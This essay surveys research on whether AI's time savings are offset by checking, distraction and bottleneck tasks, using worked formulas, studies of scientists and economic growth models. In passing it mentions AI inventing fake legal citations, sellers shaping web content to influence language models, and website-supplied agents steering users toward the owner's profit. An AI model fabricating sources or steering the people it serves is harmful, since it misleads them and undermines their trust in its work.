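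The time AI saves is fully offset if checking and repair take up as many extra hours. An offset is most likely to be found at the software firms, because their engineers already use AI heavily and were clearly producing more code. Longer reviews are consistent with an offset, but they don't prove one. If a review takes two days instead of one, the code may have waited in a queue for the extra day, without adding to anyone's working hours. The firm could then get more of the gain by adding reviewers or automating part of the review. If reviewers are instead spending twice as many hours on each change, adding reviewers would clear the queue but would not recover the lost time. Firms could find out which is happening by recording the hours people spend on each AI-assisted task, including later repairs, as Bartolucci and Vivo recommend.

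## How machine intelligence differs from connection

The internet gave people far more information but no more attention to read it with. AI can read the information itself, sort it, decide what to do and often finish the task. This is the best reason to doubt that distraction and friction will follow the same pattern with AI as with the internet. Simon's rule is that a system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. An email program shows its user nearly everything that arrives, while an AI assistant can read 100 emails and pass on the five that need an answer.

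### When the readers have AI

The employee who emailed eight colleagues about an expenses form cost her office 11 minutes, because each of them spent 3 minutes on an exchange worth only 1 minute to them. Suppose AI summaries cut those 3 minutes to 1.2. She still saves 6 minutes and spends 1 on writing, so the office's net gain is

(6 − 1) + 8 × (1 − 1.2) = 3.4 minutes

Each colleague still loses 12 seconds, but together they now lose less than she gains. The email is worth sending once the reading time falls below about 1.6 minutes.

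A bad summary could reverse this. If it left out half of what each colleague would have learned, the office would lose 0.6 minutes. AI can also make the email unnecessary, since an employee may be able to get her answer from an AI that has access to the expenses policy. A search engine could do this only if somebody had already published the answer, whereas AI can work out some answers that nobody has written down.

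AI makes sending easier too. Suppose it cuts her writing time to 12 seconds, and she starts asking questions whose answers save her only half a minute. If such a question is worth nothing to her eight colleagues but takes each of them 1.2 minutes, the office loses a net 9.3 minutes, more than it gains from two of the useful questions. If the colleagues' AI answers the question before they see it, they lose almost no time. The result depends on how much reading people are willing to leave to machines.

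### Agents on both sides of a market

*The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, considers what happens when buyers and sellers both use AI agents. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets shape how people organise businesses. These transaction costs are largely the time people spend on tasks such as finding prices, negotiating and writing contracts. AI agents can do this work very cheaply, so people may attempt deals that were once too much trouble. An agent could ask dozens of suppliers for quotes at once, or start negotiating a summer rental eighteen months ahead.

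Agents could also undo some of the harm that worried Klein. Websites mix what people want with material that holds their attention or sells them something. An agent that browses on someone's behalf could pass on only the useful part, and advertising may influence the agent less than it influences a person. If enough people used such agents, websites would earn less from capturing attention and might have to charge subscriptions.

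Sellers will respond, however. Shahidi and colleagues note that people have begun to design web content to influence language models, and they expect some firms to make their prices harder to compare. Many economists predicted that easy searching on the internet would force online shops to charge nearly the same price for the same product, but this largely did not happen. One possible reason is that people's time grew more valuable as they became more productive, so searching still used up valuable time. Agents would remove that obstacle, but they would not stop sellers from hiding prices.

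It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent provided by a website to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent is convenient and works well with that website, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the owner most. An agent that people bring themselves should serve them better, though websites may block it.

Cheap AI agents can also cause congestion, as AI has in job applications. The remedies in the chapter resemble postage. Social media sites could charge for each post, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets website owners charge AI agents that collect their pages. Most of the chapter is reasoning about likely effects, and it does not measure the overall benefit or harm.

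An arms race between agents doesn't have to use up anybody's attention. A seller's agent and a buyer's agent can exchange a thousand messages, using computing power and electricity, while the buyer and seller sleep. People lose time when they don't trust their agent to decide, or when the law makes them decide themselves. The officials in Klein's example could let AI summarise a 1,000-page complaint, but they would still have to answer for the decision.

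### Plausible mistakes and human responsibility

Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did. He argues that computers and the internet mostly helped people to calculate and to find information, and that a page found online was the same as the page on a library shelf. A spreadsheet can spread a wrong number, but its arithmetic is reliable, whereas AI can invent a source that looks real. In spring 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court, and the opposing lawyers found them before the firm did.

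A lawyer who finds a case with a search engine has to judge whether it helps her client. If AI supplies the case, she also has to make sure that it exists. This extra checking requires the expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey also points out that agents make mistakes more damaging, because an agent can move money or delete a database before anyone has read its output.

Frey is right that this burden is new, but it may change. A simple program can check whether a case exists, leaving the lawyer with the harder question of whether it supports her argument. His figures are also dated. He cites an estimate that American labour productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, adjusted for how intensively firms used their workers and machines. Output per hour has since grown by 2.4% in a year, but this figure is not adjusted in that way, so the two are not directly comparable.

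People may still have to check AI's work even after it becomes reliable, because in law, medicine and regulated finance somebody has to answer for the result. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have checked AI-drafted text by traditional research. Who has to answer is partly up to governments and courts. Shahidi and colleagues describe an unsettled argument over whether the user who relies on an AI or the company that built it should pay for its mistakes. If the company paid, its customers would have less reason to check everything, but the company might charge more or refuse risky work.

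Oman Observer's *AI addicts won't make better workers* (2026), an essay from Project Syndicate, goes further and argues that AI could lower output per worker. It bases this on the history of web search, in which Google won users with a clean, fast page before sponsored results and junk links made searching harder. According to the essay, AI companies will get people hooked on a cheap service and then raise prices.

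The evidence for a fall in output is weak because it comes largely from the writer's own experience of wrong answers. A search engine can also get worse and still be much faster than a library. But the essay is right that a tool that saves attention today may stop doing so once its owner needs more revenue. Shahidi and colleagues think some agents will be free and carry advertising. Advertising would give an assistant's owner a reason to keep people talking to it, just as it gives social media companies a reason to keep people scrolling.

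Brynjolfsson is more optimistic. He told Krugman he had bet Gordon that productivity growth in the 2020s would be well above official American projections. He expects large gains once companies reorganise around AI, and he co-founded a company that sells advice on doing so.

### What distraction costs when machines speed up

These arguments leave open how much it matters if people remain distracted while machines get faster. Suppose people must do a share h of a task themselves, and machines do the rest s times as fast as people used to. Distraction makes people take d times as long over their own share. If the whole task once took one unit of time,

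time = hd + (1 − h)/s

Suppose a report used to take an hour, and 12 of those minutes require human judgment (h = 0.2). Distraction stretches those 12 minutes to 15 (d = 1.25).

| Speed of the machine's share | Time without distraction | Time with distraction | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fast as a person | 60 min | 63 min | 5% |
| 10 times as fast | 16.8 min | 19.8 min | 15% |
| 100 times as fast | 12.5 min | 15.5 min | 19% |
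| Instant | 12 min | 15 min | 20% |

Distraction wastes three minutes in every row, but those minutes become a larger share of the job as faster machines shorten it. They are a twentieth of the time a report takes when the machine works at human speed, and a quarter when it works instantly. Employers would therefore have more reason to protect their staff from interruptions as AI improves.

Even so, distraction falls far short of cancelling the gain. With an instant machine, the distracted worker finishes an hour's work in 15 minutes. If the machine is instead 10 times as fast as a person, she would have to spend 55 minutes on her 12-minute share for the whole task to take an hour again.

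The result is very different when people keep most of the work. Suppose 54 of the 60 minutes need a person, and a machine does the other 6 minutes' work ten times as fast, saving 5.4 minutes. If the technology also makes people 10% slower at their share, they lose 5.4 minutes, which cancels the gain. This is close to Klein's complaint about email, which made sending and finding things faster but left people to do the thinking. AI will have the same problem in jobs where it does only a small part of the work.

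The loss from distraction also shrinks as people do less of the task. If people keep only 2% of it and machines do the rest 10 times as fast, distraction reduces output by about 4%. The loss disappears only when people do nothing. If machines were instant, distraction would still reduce output by 20%, whether people kept 12 minutes of the work or 12 seconds.

The formula assumes that the worker waits while the machine runs. If she starts another report instead, only her own time limits her output, and distraction reduces that output by 20% however fast the machine is. The human share can also grow, because it includes checking the machine's output. AI may also raise or lower d. It could interrupt people more often, but in the experiment by Dillon and colleagues it reduced the time participants spent on email.

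### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". The idea draws on Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, express it as a formula, which for two tasks is

output = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

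Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1, so that every task is essential. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

1/output = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂

If both tasks run at 10, output is 5. Raising the second to 90 brings output to 9, but raising it further can never bring output above 10. The time formula for the report is the same sum, with the person as one task and the machine as the other.

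Computing shows how weak links can limit the gains from enormous progress. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but American income per person has kept growing at roughly 2% a year, its average since 1870. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the economy would have lost 87% of its TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. By this estimate, giving machines more of the work matters far more than speeding up the work they already do. The figure is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they themselves call "heroic".

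In a simulation where AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, where the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last tasks holding back output.

The size of the gain before then depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's calculation that replacing all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. The weak-links formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2 and the people AI replaces do no other work. With σ at 0.5, output would double. If some of those people moved into the remaining tasks, the gain would be larger.

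Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this reasoning largely explains why economists expect so much less from AI than the people who build it. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Jones's case sensible but expects automation to come sooner, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The disagreement is mostly about how long people will remain necessary. In the report example, faster machines can make the work at most 5 times as fast if people keep a fifth of it, and at most 50 times as fast if they keep a fiftieth.

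Past computers are an imperfect guide to that question. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. AI has begun to help with such decisions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that the 1,819 scientists they studied, all ChatGPT users, often asked it to suggest what to investigate.

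AI's proposals still need direction. The physicist Matthew Schwartz used Anthropic's model Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026) describes many of these connections as technically correct but unremarkable until experts steered the work towards questions that mattered in their fields.

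### Mathematics and software that computers can check

Mathematics comes closest to not needing people to check the work. A program called a proof checker can test every step of a formal proof, so nobody has to read the proof to know it is valid. Somebody should still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open math problems as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. But in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists argue that solving famous problems is only a stand-in for the real aim, which is understanding.

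How much of the work people still do therefore depends on what counts as output. People may contribute almost nothing to producing a correct theorem, in which case their distractions hardly matter. But if the goal is for a mathematician to understand the proof, she may need months to absorb it however fast a machine found it, and interruptions or lost practice hinder her as much as ever. An engineer can use a faster algorithm without understanding why it works, but mathematicians need to understand more to choose the next problems, unless AI becomes better at choosing them too.

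Formal verification does the same for software by proving that a program has a particular property. It used to be extremely slow, and verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude has written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Developers can rely on such a proof without reviewing every line, which removes some of the work that slowed the software firms in Chen and Stratton's study. But a proof that a program cannot crash under certain conditions doesn't show that it does what customers want. People still have to judge that, and they can be as distracted as before when they do.

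### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

Most sciences have no proof checker. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

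Scientists spent part of the time AI saved them checking its output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 89% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For someone who saves 7 hours, a quarter is an hour and 45 minutes. That is a substantial offset, but most of the gain remains. The scientists estimated these figures themselves, and Hall notes that they were recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

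Checking an AI's prediction in the laboratory often requires running an experiment. A scientist has to make a protein and test it in a living system to know whether AI has predicted its function correctly. James Zou, who builds automated laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that machines can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

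A longer list of ideas can still help if scientists choose well from it. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and 10% are right. If AI lets it pick from a better list, so that 15% are right, it makes 50% more discoveries with the same equipment. Mihai Codreanu hopes AI can help rank ideas in this way. But he said in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) that the survey hadn't measured the quality of the hypotheses, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

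Similar delays appear in research that needs no laboratory. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of access to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. Over the following six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but submitted or posted no more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. The trial also understates the tool's effect on people who use it, because many in the control group used AI anyway. For data analysis, 35% of the control group used AI, compared with 42% of those given access.

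Anthropic has also estimated how much research output could grow if AI took over more of the process. A Korean summary of its report on scientific research, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives a doubling of output in statistics and computer science with current AI, and a 15- or 16-fold increase if AI did every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios based on assumptions, not forecasts. In the time formula, a limit of 16 would mean that a sixteenth of the original work remained. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

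Distraction reduces output less when a project depends on slow experiments. Suppose a project takes ten months, of which two are human judgment, three are experiments that can't be sped up, and five are work that AI can do instantly. If distraction stretches the two months of judgment to two and a half, the project takes 5.5 months instead of 5, and output falls by 9%. Without the experiments, the same distraction would reduce output by 20%. Researchers can also deal with some distractions while they wait for experiments. For example, a biologist can answer email during the three weeks it takes cells to grow.
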